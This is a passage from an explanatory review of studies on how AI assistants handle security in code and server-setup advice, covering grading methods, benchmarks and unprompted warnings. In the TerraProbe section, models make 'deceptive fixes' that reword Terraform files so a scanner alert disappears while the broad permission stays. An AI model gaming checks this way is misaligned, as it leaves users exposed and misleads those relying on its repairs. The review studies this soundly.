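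Blain and Noiseux also asked the models to review their own code, and the models recognised 70 of 89 proven flaws. So the models often had the relevant knowledge but did not use it while writing the code. Wang and colleagues had models re-examine their code as a security expert would. For novice-style prompts, this cut injection flaws from 30.8% to 19.8%, but access-control flaws only from 49.8% to 42.4%. A model can spot a dangerous command in its own code more easily than it can work out an access rule that the user never stated.

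Elgedawy and colleagues graded the same programs in two ways and got different results. With a security-conscious persona, the number of flaws found by hand fell for three of the four models and rose from 12 to 20 for Gemini, while the number found by CodeQL, an automated scanner, showed almost no overall change. The researchers also kept asking for revisions until each program worked or they gave up, so the programs differ in more than the persona. CodeQL most often flagged web programs for running in debug mode, which exposes their inner workings to visitors. This result is closest to a novice's setup problem because debug mode is a setting, and CodeQL flagged it with and without the persona.

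Nearly all of this evidence concerns program code, and wording may affect setup advice differently. Recommending a VPN instead of an open port takes no difficult arithmetic, so asking for security might help more with the photo server than it did with memory handling in C, but none of the four studies tested this.

Asking for security can also stop an application from working. In one version, Farinha gave the model requirements from a security manual, selected without knowledge of the tests. Only 21 of the 28 applications worked, compared with 26 under the plain prompt, though 86% of the working ones withstood every attack. One application would not start because the test supplied a secret key of only 11 characters, and another rejected the password "pass1". A novice may see this kind of security check as just another error to get rid of.

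A novice may not know to ask for security. The photo owner is thinking about photos, and even the developers in Acar and colleagues' experiment rarely mentioned security. A novice who does add "securely" still cannot judge whether the answer is secure. The assistant's provider could make the request for every user by adding it to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each message. Blain and Noiseux put their instruction there, and the share of vulnerable programs fell by only four percentage points.

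## Grading the answers

The share of answers graded as insecure depends heavily on the grader. Blain and Noiseux's own tool, for example, produced different results from two common scanners. Setup advice is even harder to grade because it often mixes explanations, commands and files. Suppose the owner of the photo server asks how to reach it from outside the home. The assistant replies with router instructions, a command that switches off the server's firewall, and a configuration file for the photo program. Researchers could grade this reply in five ways.

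| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule scanner | Configuration files or code | A list of broken rules | Advice in prose, and dangers that no rule covers |
| Checklist | A machine set up as the answer directs | Pass or fail for each item | Anything not on the list, and often whether an attacker can reach the machine |
| Human experts | The question and the whole answer | A label with reasons | Faults they overlook, and a shared idea of how strict to be |
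| AI judge | The question, the answer and grading instructions | A label or score with reasons | Many faults that the instructions do not point to |
| Test machine | The answer, carried out step by step | Whether the service works and which attacks succeed | Attacks nobody tried, and ways in which the user's machine differs |

### Scanners and checklists

A scanner would check the photo program's configuration file but miss the firewall command if it appears only in the chat text. Scanners are still popular for grading cloud configurations because they are cheap to run and give repeatable results. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) grades files for Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool, mainly by their compliance with two scanners, Checkov and Trivy.

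A clean scan is weak evidence of security, at least for program code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) compared the alerts of two scanners with the results of independent security tests. In one set of Python tasks, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The scanners flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. In another set, built from tasks whose solutions tend to trigger alerts, the scanners caught most insecure programs, but an AI judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs as safe. Scanners may do better on configuration files, where an insecure setting is often on its own line.

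A scanner can also flag a setting that the task requires. The applications in *BaxBench* must accept connections on every network address of their container so that the tests can reach them, but one scanner reports this as a fault. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the alert on to the models, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. This made the applications unreachable, so the attacks failed too. For one model, the share of applications that at least one attack succeeded against dropped from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked and resisted every attack also dropped, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

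The best-known configuration checklists are the CIS Benchmarks, published by the Center for Internet Security. CIS says volunteers, vendors and its own staff discuss each draft until they reach consensus. Level 1 items are basic settings that should leave a machine usable. Level 2 items are for places where security is paramount, and they can cause trouble if applied carelessly. Level 1 is the more sensible standard for a home photo server. Some items need a person to check them, and CIS leaves these out of the overall score.

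A checklist score also reflects settings that the assistant's answer didn't change. *A Unified Compliance Aggregator Framework for Automated Multi-Tool Security Assessment* (Paul and Alsmadi, 2026) found that an unmodified copy of Ubuntu 22.04, a common version of Linux, passed 137 of 237 Level 1 checks (57.8%). An answer that changed nothing would therefore leave 100 failures. Researchers should run the checklist before and after following the answer and compare the results.

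Even a change in the score can mislead, because every item has the same weight. When Paul and Alsmadi switched on the firewall, tightened remote login and disabled two unneeded services, the score rose only to 58.6%, although confirmed network vulnerabilities fell from four to zero. On another test machine, the same changes lowered the score from 64.3% to 60.7%. The checklist also could not detect flaws in a deliberately vulnerable web application on one of the machines, because it covers only the operating system.

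### Experts and AI judges

Experts can read the whole reply and consider who is asking, but they often disagree. Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, label 50 programs as secure or insecure. They agreed on 33. One labelled 30 programs secure and the other only 17, so they would have agreed on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

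Chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.34 for "secure" plus 0.40 × 0.66 for "insecure", or 0.468. Kappa is (0.66 − 0.468) ÷ (1 − 0.468) = 0.36, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The same engineer was stricter in 15 of the 17 disagreements, so the two differed mainly in their threshold for calling an answer "insecure". *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) found agreement barely above chance when three cloud-security practitioners judged whether test scenarios were relevant to security.

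Written rules probably help graders agree. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026), a study of AI repairs to cloud configurations, gave three annotators a codebook with criteria and examples, and refined it after a trial on ten cases. The annotators' average kappa was 0.78, but they were classifying repairs, which may be easier than grading answers.

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers, but how often it agrees with people depends on what it is asked to decide. In Lunghi and colleagues' test, the AI judge matched one engineer on 74% of the programs and the other on 72%, more often than the engineers matched each other. This suggests that the judge's strictness fell between theirs, but does not show that the judge was right. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used an AI judge for a narrower task, deciding whether a reported fault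 matched the evidence for a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security agreed with each other on all 50 sampled cases, and the judge agreed with them on 48.

Specific instructions also help an AI reviewer find faults. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to find insecure patterns in real configuration scripts. The models missed more than half when given a general request, but found at least 67% when given step-by-step instructions. For the photo server, "Does the reply tell the user to switch off the firewall?" is therefore a better question than "Is this reply secure?" The two models tested are now old, but AI judges still need checking, since *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes their decisions as sensitive to the choice of model, the task format and the prompt. People should therefore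 grade a sample of the same answers too.

### Trying the answer on a machine

The most direct method is to follow the answer on a disposable machine and then attack the machine. This also catches advice that does not work. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) reports that 42.7% of AI-written templates with correct syntax failed when deployed.

Surviving the attacks shows only that those particular attacks failed. *BaxBench* began with a handwritten list of suspected exploits for each application, and a real attacker may try something else. Some applications also cannot be fully tested. In Farinha's test, five of the 28 applications written from the plain prompt could not go through every security test. With added security requirements the number was ten, because more applications refused the inputs that the attacks needed. These applications need a separate category,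 because counting them as secure would give them credit for tests they did not complete, and counting them as insecure would penalise strict input checks.

The test must also start where an attacker would. A scan of the photo server from inside the home network shows which services are running, but not which connections the router lets in from the internet.

### Harmful instructions and missing protections

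A reply can endanger the photo server by telling the owner to switch off the firewall, or by explaining how to put the server online but not mentioning that the default password should be replaced. A grader can point to the line containing the harmful firewall instruction, but will notice the missing password advice only by knowing what the reply should have included.

Graders can always think of another protection to require, and one who expects login limits, automatic updates, intrusion alerts and tested backups will fail nearly every short answer. Before reading any answers, researchers should therefore decide which few protections the task requires. One reasonable test is whether an attacker could get in if the user followed the reply exactly and did nothing else. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) took a similar approach to AI-written login systems, first comparing the code with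 published security requirements and then attacking the running programs to see whether the missing protections mattered in practice.

Graders also need to treat warnings separately, because a warning does not make an open port safer but does give the user a chance to choose differently. The following table separates these outcomes, using invented figures for 50 replies to questions like the one about the photo server.

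| Outcome | When to assign it | Harmful instruction | Missing protection | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | The service works and the grader finds neither fault | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Insecure with a warning | The service works, and the reply names the danger | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Insecure without a warning | The service works, and the reply does not name the danger | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Unusable | The service does not work, or the assistant declines to help | 2 | 0 | 9 |

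A reply with both faults counts as a harmful instruction. "Be careful about security" does not count as a warning, because it names no danger. If the assistant asks a question first, researchers can give a scripted answer and grade the next reply.

Two of the unusable replies in the table contain a harmful instruction. If the owner switches off the firewall and the photos still do not load, the owner has lost the firewall's protection without fixing the problem. A study that discards unusable answers would not record this harm.

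### From grades to rates

The same 50 grades can produce several rates:

| Measure | Formula | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure recommendation rate | Replies in the two insecure rows ÷ all replies | 14 ÷ 50 = 28% |
| Share that work and are secure | Secure replies ÷ all replies | 27 ÷ 50 = 54% |
| Secure share of working replies | Secure replies ÷ working replies | 27 ÷ 41 = 66% |
| Finding density | Scanner findings ÷ resources in the file | 12 ÷ 4 = 3 per resource |

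Counting the two harmful but unusable replies as insecure would raise the insecure rate to 32%, so researchers have to state whether they count such replies. The choice of denominator can also change the conclusion. In Farinha's test, the added security requirements considerably raised the share of working applications that were secure. But fewer applications worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28.

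Finding density applies only to answers that contain configuration files. A resource is one item that the file declares, such as a server or a storage area. Density tends to fall as files get longer, so Shaw compares only files of similar size. A missing label also raises density as much as an open database does, unless researchers weight the findings by severity.

Each rate comes from a sample of questions and needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of answers and *z* as 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

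[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 14 insecure answers out of 50, the Wilson interval is (0.318 ± 0.130) ÷ 1.077, or about 17.5% to 41.7%. An assistant with a true rate of either 20% or 40% could plausibly produce this result. With 56 insecure answers out of 200, the rate would be the same but the interval would narrow to between 22.2% and 34.6%. If none of the 50 answers is insecure, a simpler textbook formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval extends from 0% to 7.1%.

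The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If researchers ask ten questions five times each, and every question gets the same grade each time, they learn little more than they would from ten answers. If three of the ten questions get insecure answers, the interval runs from 10.8% to 60.3%. The interval also doesn't account for disagreement between graders. Lunghi and colleagues' two engineers would have reported insecure rates of 40% and 66% for the same 50 programs, a gap wider than the interval around 28%.

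### A reviewer that stopped at five

Capping the number of faults a reviewer can list can make a comparison of assistants meaningless. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), a study from Dakota State University, examined scripts that office workers might request. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each wrote three Python programs, one to collect product data from websites, one to send templated emails and one to sort files into folders. The coding agent Claude Code then reviewed each script for common vulnerabilities, with the instruction "Do not list more than 5".

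The reviewer returned 45 findings for the nine scripts, so it must have listed exactly five for each. A script with five faults and one with thirty would have received the same count, and each chatbot was bound to get 15. After Claude Code merged the duplicates, 17 kinds of fault remained, of which 13 appeared in ChatGPT's scripts, 14 in Copilot's and 12 in Gemini's. The chatbots may be equally safe, as Kahn and Hastings conclude, but this study cannot show it, because these totals mostly reflect how much the five-item lists overlapped. The severity scores added up from these totals have the same problem.

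The reviewer may also have filled its list because the prompt asked for faults. The study didn't test this by including a script known to be safe, and nobody confirmed the findings by hand. The reported faults range from a flaw that could let an attacker reach a company's internal network to code that never runs. Kahn and Hastings acknowledge that the cap may have kept some faults off the list, and that a single script per prompt does not show how much a chatbot's output varies.

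The list of 17 is still a useful starting point. Researchers could ask about each kind of fault in every script, with no cap, and mix in some scripts that experts consider safe.

### Repairs that only silence the scanner

A novice who runs a scanner might paste each alert into a chat and apply the suggested changes until the alert disappears. *TerraProbe* tests whether such repairs remove the danger. Alsaid and colleagues gave three models Terraform files, each with one alert from the scanner Checkov, and asked for a minimal fix. Of the 96 files, 28 had a fault that someone had planted and 68 came from real projects. Five layers of checks followed, with these results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

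| Layer | What has to be true | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original alert is gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| 2 | The scanner finds no fault anywhere in the file | 10 (10.4%) |
| 3 | Terraform accepts the file's structure | 87 (90.6%) |
| 4 | Terraform can work out what it would build | 38 (39.6%) |
| 5 | Researchers can compare this plan with the plan for the original file | 37 (38.5%) |

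The researchers applied the scanner checks and the Terraform checks in parallel, which is why more repairs passed the third layer than the second. The task partly explains the drop from 83.3% to 10.4%. The researchers told the models to leave unrelated parts alone, so a good repair could leave other alerts in place. Many of the real files also failed the fourth layer, regardless of the repair, because the test environment lacked other components they needed. When the researchers supplied substitutes, 45 real files reached the fifth layer, up from 14.

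Passing the fifth layer means only that a comparison is possible, so people judged the 37 repairs that reached it. All 23 repairs of planted faults were sound. Of the 14 repairs to real files, three were sound, one left the alert in place, and ten removed the alert but not the danger. According to the paper, nine of those ten involved a single rule against permissions that cover every resource in a cloud account. The model rearranged the text so that the rule no longer matched, but the broad permission remained. Alsaid and colleagues call such repairs "deceptive fixes", though they found no evidence of intent.

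According to the paper, these ten repairs pass all five layers, but its tables list new scanner alerts for nine of them, so those nine cannot have passed the second layer. A full rescan would have caught them. It would also have raised new alerts about ten of the 23 sound repairs to planted faults, so a rescan alone cannot separate good repairs from bad ones.

Ten out of 14 is 71.4%, with a Wilson interval from 45.4% to 88.3%, and the true share may be lower still. The annotators found no deceptive fixes among the 31 repairs that became testable only with the substitutes, so the share across both groups is ten out of 45, or 22%. The other two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had similar rates in the first group, but all three models are old. The study is better evidence that a danger can remain after its alert disappears than of how often this happens. To catch such cases, a grader has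 to check what access the repaired file grants, for example with a tool that simulates cloud permissions.

### What a fair human baseline needs

An insecure rate of 28% may be better or worse than what people manage without an assistant. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) sets out conditions for a fair comparison. People and models should get the same instructions, and their code should run in the same environment. The people's experience should be comparable to the models' ability. Researchers should also check that the code works before grading its security.

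People and models can interpret the same instructions differently. In the paper's trial run, models sometimes returned only the answer to a programming exercise, when a person would have understood that it called for a program. Of the 3,900 samples planned from five models, 3,832 ran and 2,615 (67%) gave the correct result. At that rate, a researcher who wants 50 working answers would need to collect about 75. Some models never solved certain exercises, so the correct samples did not cover the same exercises for every model.

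Egli and Balebako took the human solutions from public websites, and for the harder puzzles they chose solutions by high-ranking programmers. All the human solutions worked, which they attribute to this selection. They therefore present the trial as a test of the method, not as evidence that people write better code. For the photo server, a guide by a professional administrator would be a similarly unfair baseline. The fair comparison is with other novices who have the same server and goal, and can search the web but have no assistant.

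Grading only the setups that work can hide harm to novices. Suppose 40 out of 50 people get their server online with an assistant, ten of them insecurely, while ten out of 50 succeed without one, four of them insecurely. With the assistant, 75% of the working servers are secure, compared with 60% without it, but the assistant's group has put ten insecure servers online and the other group four.

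## What assistants recommend in a first answer

Few researchers have tested the step-by-step instructions and commands that a novice gets when asking for setup advice in a chat window. Most of the evidence on first answers comes from configuration files, because a scanner can check thousands of files without anyone carrying out the steps.

### A web server and a home network

In *AI-Driven Insecurity*, Abbott (2025) asked seven AI models for step-by-step instructions for setting up Apache, a widely used web server program, on Rocky Linux, a free operating system popular on servers. Abbott compared their responses to two prompts, one of which focused on security.

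The task is a good test because a standard Rocky installation has two protections that can stop a new website from working. The firewall blocks visitors until someone opens the web ports. SELinux, which limits what each program may access, can stop Apache from reading a folder until someone labels it as web content. An impatient user can instead get the site working by switching both protections off.

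Abbott concluded that models often do not adequately account for good security practice by default, and that they need a security-focused prompt to give more secure guidance. That looks like a specification failure. The study also included a baseline scan of the Rocky machine, according to the SANS Technology Institute's *Research Review Journal* (2026), which presents work by students at that US security college. A test of one program on one operating system can show that such gaps occur, but not how common they are in the advice novices get.

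Red Hot Cyber's *Artificial intelligence and security?* (2025) retells a similar case, in which a journalist at the news site Cybernews wanted to open the control pages of several home devices by name instead of by IP address, over encrypted connections. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all recommended listing the device names in the internet's public directory, pointing them at the home connection and opening the two standard web ports. This would have let anyone on the internet reach the login pages of the firewall and the file storage. When the journalist raised the danger, the assistants acknowledged that encryption could work differently inside the home network.

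The advice is appealing partly because it would probably have worked. Encrypted connections need a certificate, and the organisations that issue free ones often check a domain by connecting to it from outside, which requires an open port. They also accept a code placed in the domain's public DNS records, which doesn't require an open port.

Gemini also warned the journalist against running scripts from the internet. It then wrote a script that ran a container with administrator rights and connected unnecessarily to a database that still had its default login.

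This is one person's story, and Red Hot Cyber does not give the wording of the questions. The wording matters because an assistant can easily read a request to make devices available under domain names as a request to publish them. The journalist also ran a separate firewall, a storage server and virtual machines at home, which few novices do.

### Files by models and files by people

Neither case shows whether people would have done better. Shaw built the GenIaC-SecBench benchmark to test this for infrastructure as code. Its 100 scenarios are written requests for cloud infrastructure. Sixty are simple requests for a single service, such as a storage area or a server. The other 40 combine networks, access rights, databases and monitoring.

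Nine models wrote the files, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three small local models. Newer models now outperform all nine. Some models ran with more than one reasoning setting, so there were 12 configurations, which together produced 1,196 completed files. Three scanners (Checkov, Trivy and KICS) reported 38,803 findings in these files. Shaw then ran the same scanners on 634 human-written templates.

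The main measure is finding density, calculated from the combined findings of all three scanners. One open port can therefore count three times, but this is also true in the human files.

Density, the number of faults per resource, is misleading when files differ in size. If a file declares only one storage area and the scanners report six faults in it, its density is six. Adding five minor connecting resources that break no rules lowers the density to one, although the storage area is as exposed as before. Something like this probably explains why density in the human files fell from 4.51 in files with a single resource to 1.10 in files with 20 or more.

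Ignoring size would have given contradictory results. The median density for Claude Opus 4.6 was 4.00 on simple scenarios and 0.68 on complex ones, while the human median was 1.00. The same model looks four times worse than people on small jobs and a third better on large ones. Shaw therefore compared files only within groups of similar size:

| Resources in the file | Density in model files ÷ density in human files |
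|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

Averaged over these groups, every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density, and the pooled figure was 3.50. Shaw takes the narrow range as a sign that the cause is not specific to any one company and is probably public training data full of permissive defaults. But every model also received the same prompts, and about half of those asked for something insecure, so models that simply followed instructions would also have similar results.

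Trivy and KICS rated 18% of their findings critical or high, and half low or informational. Checkov's findings are not included in these figures because it grades severity only with a paid subscription. The comparison with human-written files counts every finding equally, so it does not show that models leave 3.5 times as many serious security problems.

Many of the files would not have worked either. Only 27% to 35% of those from the leading models passed a structural check. The scans included the files that failed, although a cloud provider would have rejected many of them before anything went online.

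### The gap in the smallest files

The 4.9 is the most worrying figure for novices, who are more likely to ask for a single server or storage area than for a corporate network. Shaw points out that people also tend to check a five-line file less carefully than a long one. Most of the drop in the gap comes between one resource and two, and the gap rises again between the fourth and fifth groups, although the paper describes it as shrinking steadily with file size.

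Part of that first drop may come from undercounted resources. If human files with one resource average 4.51 findings, a ratio of 4.9 implies about 22 findings on a single resource in the model files, which is a lot even for three scanners. Shaw reports that the program for counting resources missed some in CloudFormation and Kubernetes files. In the models' files, it counted an average of only 0.90 resources per CloudFormation file and 1.15 per Kubernetes file. Shaw therefore warns against comparing densities between formats.

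The same problem would distort the one-resource group. If a file declares five resources but the program counts only one, the file ends up in that group with the findings from all five. The two formats account for 240 of the 1,196 files, and undercounting would put many of them in this group.

The count was most reliable for Terraform files, where the average density was 4.60 for models and 2.75 for people, without matching on size. The models' files were about ten times as long, which should have lowered their density. The models' density is therefore probably higher than people's, but a fivefold gap on the smallest jobs needs a recount.

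### What the prompts asked for

The first version of the paper described its prompts as function-only, but Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, found that most of the published prompts prescribed a security setting. One asked for a server with a public address and an "open SSH port", which is used for remote login. Another asked for a private storage area that keeps old versions of its files. Shaw confirmed Chauhan's finding and rewrote the analysis.

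The two researchers sorted the 100 prompts by different rules and agreed on 75 of them:

| What the prompt asked for | Prompts, by Shaw's rules | Prompts, by Chauhan's rules | Density relative to human files, Shaw | Density relative to human files, Chauhan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure setting | 52 | 49 | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| A protection | 33 | 41 | 2.39 | 3.38 |
| Function only | 15 | 10 | 4.01 | 2.50 |
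| All prompts | 100 | 100 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

The function-only prompts are the ones that matter for steering. The models did worst on these prompts under one set of rules and best under the other. Each result is based on 10 or 15 prompts, and moving a few of them between categories changes the conclusion. Shaw therefore declines to say how secure the models are by default and calls for a larger set of function-only prompts.

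Many of the disputed prompts were complex and asked for both private and public access, such as private connections inside the system and a public entrance for visitors. A website needs a public entrance, so calling it insecure would penalise a model for doing what the task requires. Some of this disagreement is therefore about what counts as an insecure setting.

The overall gap does not depend on the prompts that asked for insecure settings. Without them, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human density by either set of rules. Even prompts that requested a protection produced files well above the human level, probably because scanners check many settings on each resource and a prompt names only one or two. The range across companies was narrow, but without the insecure requests it widened to 2.40 to 3.87 by one set of rules and 2.48 to 4.21 by the other.

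Researchers can sort the faults in a single answer in the same way. In an example from Firouzi and colleagues, a novice developer in a hurry asked ChatGPT for an Ansible playbook, a file that configures servers automatically. It had to fetch a file from an unencrypted web address and "encrypt it with SHA1". SHA-1 is an outdated way of fingerprinting data and doesn't encrypt anything. The researchers found six faults in the reply. The unencrypted connection and the weak algorithm came from the request. The assistant added the others, including secrets written into the file and administrator rights by default. Counting all six against the assistant would blame it for the user's choices, but leaving out the requested ones would ignore that it followed a mistaken instruction without comment.

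### Who the benchmark's answers were for

Shaw's standing instructions told the model to act as a "senior cloud infrastructure engineer" and return production-ready files in a single code block with no other text. They did not mention security. The request for production-ready files makes the results somewhat more damaging for companies that generate infrastructure automatically, since such files ought to be secure.

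The benchmark is also a poor test of advice to novices because models are allowed to write only code, so they cannot warn the user, explain a setting or ask who needs access. If a model leaves a login port open in the file, the benchmark cannot show whether the same model would have told the user to restrict it in a chat.

The 634 human-written files in the comparison also differ somewhat from a novice's work. They came from three public collections of production-style and reference templates. Their authors were not working on Shaw's scenarios, and some probably kept their examples short on purpose, which could raise or lower the baseline. A novice writing a first cloud template from scratch might do far worse than these authors, and perhaps worse than the models. But many novices without an assistant would copy a published template, and for them the human-written files are a reasonable stand-in,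 provided they find a template that fits their task.

Experts did not agree on how well the scenarios test security. Three cloud-security practitioners rated a sample on four criteria without seeing each other's scores. Shaw measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.391 on whether a scenario was realistic, 0.266 on whether it contained invented details, 0.210 on whether its design made sense, and 0.059 on whether it was a relevant test of security.

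The last figure may overstate the disagreement, because the experts scored relevance from one to five and Fleiss' kappa treats a four and a five as a complete mismatch. Even so, a different panel might have chosen quite different scenarios, which would have changed the average density. The scenarios also came from one of the tested models, which adds an unknown bias.

### Extended thinking

A user who gets a poor first answer can sometimes switch on extended thinking, which makes the model work through a problem before it replies. On the 60 simple scenarios, this setting lowered Claude Opus 4.6's density by 13.2%. Telling the model to reason step by step lowered it by only 1.3%, which could easily be chance. GPT-5's high-effort setting lowered its density by 10.2%, but that could be chance too.

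The gain for Claude is small compared with the gap with the human files, since a 13% cut would lower a ratio of 3.5 to about 3.0. It is also less certain than it looks, because extended thinking required a higher temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and Shaw could not change one without the other. After correction for the many pairs of configurations compared, none of the differences between the three versions of Claude Opus 4.6 remained significant.

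The model did very little thinking. In a typical simple scenario, it used 29 tokens (short pieces of text) for thinking, compared with 886 for the whole reply. In complex scenarios, the figures were 151 and 18,533. The result is therefore weak evidence of what longer reasoning could do. A model may write out a storage area's setup from memory without reasoning about it.

### Prompts with no security wording

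*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (August 2026) has fewer scenarios but compares wordings more cleanly. Its 17 scenarios cover file storage, encryption keys and private networks in Amazon's cloud. The researchers wrote each scenario with three levels of security guidance. The first contained no security wording, so it is close to function-only. The second added general guidelines on encryption, blocking public access and protecting data in transit. The third named the scanners' rules and the settings that would satisfy them.

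Each prompt also came in two forms, one with an example of a secure configuration and one without. With five attempts per prompt, each of the seven models made 170 attempts at each level. The scanners checked only files whose structure Terraform accepted, which was 79% to 85% of those from the three large models. A file passed Trivy if it had no critical, high or medium findings:

| Files that passed Trivy, out of 170 attempts | No security wording | General guidelines | Named rules |
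|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 102 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 |

When the prompts didn't mention security, the three models together passed 11 of 510 attempts. Half of the 510 attempts included a secure example to imitate, which made almost no difference. This is the most direct evidence so far that models leave out protections when nobody asks for them.

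The general guidelines helped far more here than general reminders did in the studies of program code, raising Claude's passes from 4 to 102. However, the guidelines named concrete measures, and a model can add encryption to a storage area with a few standard lines. A novice is unlikely to write such guidelines, but an assistant's provider could write them.

Naming the rules did not always improve results further. GPT-5.4 fell from 51 passes to 24 because, according to the paper, its files became more complicated and tied encryption keys and logs together in ways Trivy could not follow. The four smaller open models hardly improved at any level. One of them, WizardCoder, produced a valid file in 78% of its attempts across all levels but passed Trivy in fewer than 1% of those.

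The results look even worse for Checkov, where a file had to break no rules to pass. Without security wording, none of the three large models passed once. Even with the rules named, Claude passed 31 times and the other two passed twice each. The two rules the models broke most often require storage to send a notice when its contents change and to keep a second copy in another region. Breaking either rule doesn't let a stranger in, and a family that stores photos in the cloud might sensibly decide not to pay for a second copy.

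Published human templates would often fail such a standard too. The median human file in Shaw's collection had one scanner finding per resource, so at least half of those files had a finding. The Terraform benchmark shows how much the wording matters for three large models, but it has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a novice would have done better without them.

The researchers also gave the models the scanners' reports and asked for a new version. The share of GPT-5.4's valid files that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, so the model could evidently meet many of the rules once it saw which ones it had broken. Some repairs may have stopped the alert without fixing the problem, as happened in Alsaid and colleagues' study, but no one checked these files for that.

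### Whether a model can name the weakness

In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise insecure settings. They collected 148 configuration scripts from public projects and confirmed by hand that these contained 229 weaknesses of nine kinds, such as empty passwords, administrator rights by default and services open to every address. GPT-4 then turned each script into a written request. Eight models had to write a script from each request and report any weaknesses in what they wrote. In a separate task, the models inspected the original scripts.

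In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the models. The models rarely mentioned a weakness when the prompt asked only for a script, so in all the main runs the researchers told them to look for weaknesses.

GPT-4 did best, naming 57.5% of the known weaknesses while writing scripts (recall). Of the weaknesses it reported, 52.5% were on the researchers' list (precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.549 out of 1. GPT-4 was better at spotting services open to every address (0.744) than unencrypted web connections (0.452). StarCoder, a model trained mainly on code, found no weaknesses.

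These models date from 2023, and today's would presumably score much higher. The study also gives little evidence of how often an assistant recommends a weak setting, because the requests came from scripts that already contained one. A detailed request may have included the weakness, as the playbook request that named SHA-1 did. The finding that training can change the behaviour is more durable. After further training on examples with weaknesses pointed out, CodeLlama's scores rose from about 0.3 to between 0.77 and 0.86, and its scripts also worked more often.

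A model that reports more dangers can also report false ones. Li and colleagues list several weaknesses that the models found outside the nine kinds. One is a folder with mode 755, which the paper also calls excessively permissive. CodeLlama said this mode lets any user on the system read and write to the folder, but only the owner can write to it. A novice who believed the warning might change the mode to 750 and, like the poster on the LinuxQuestions forum, find that the website's form no longer works.

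## Whether assistants warn about risks the user did not raise

A novice may bring an insecure setting into the conversation. Suppose the owner of the photo server pastes in a configuration file copied from an old guide and asks why the thumbnails look blurred. The file still contains the default administrator password. If the assistant fixes the thumbnails but doesn't mention the password, the owner has no reason to suspect a problem.

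Researchers can test whether an assistant gives unprompted warnings, which are security cautions the user did not ask for. They put a known flaw in a question about something else and check whether the answer mentions the flaw.

Unprompted warnings matter because users rarely ask about security. In the coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), no participant put a security requirement in the first prompt, although they could describe security concerns when researchers asked. The developers in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) knew that researchers would grade their code for security, but only seven mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task.

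### A disabled check in a question about stray characters

*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest version of the test. In one example, a script visits a list of web addresses and saves the address where each visit ends. The user asks why "%0A" appears at the end of every saved address. The script also contains "verify=False", which switches off certificate checking. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained the stray characters, but none mentioned that certificate checking was off.

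In this script the harm would be small, since an attacker could do little more than make it save wrong addresses. But the user may reuse the line in a script that sends a password.

For the main study, the team took Python and JavaScript questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2015 and 2024 and dropped those that mentioned security. They ran CodeQL on the rest and chose 300 with insecure code. A forum reader had pointed out a security problem in half of these. Nobody had done so for the rest, and in those the researchers renamed variables and rearranged the code so that the models could not simply recall the original. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B answered every question, and three researchers read the 900 answers.

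| Answers that warned about the flaw | A forum reader had raised security | No reader had, and the code was rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

Across both halves, 197 of the 900 answers (22%) contained a warning. Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the first half because they had seen the forum's warnings in training. That is plausible, but flaws that forum readers notice are probably also easier to spot, and the rewriting made the second half harder to read.

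The models warned most often about private information written to log files (31% of relevant answers) and keys or passwords written into the code (30%). They warned about debug mode, one of the flaws most like a setup mistake, in only 14% of relevant answers.

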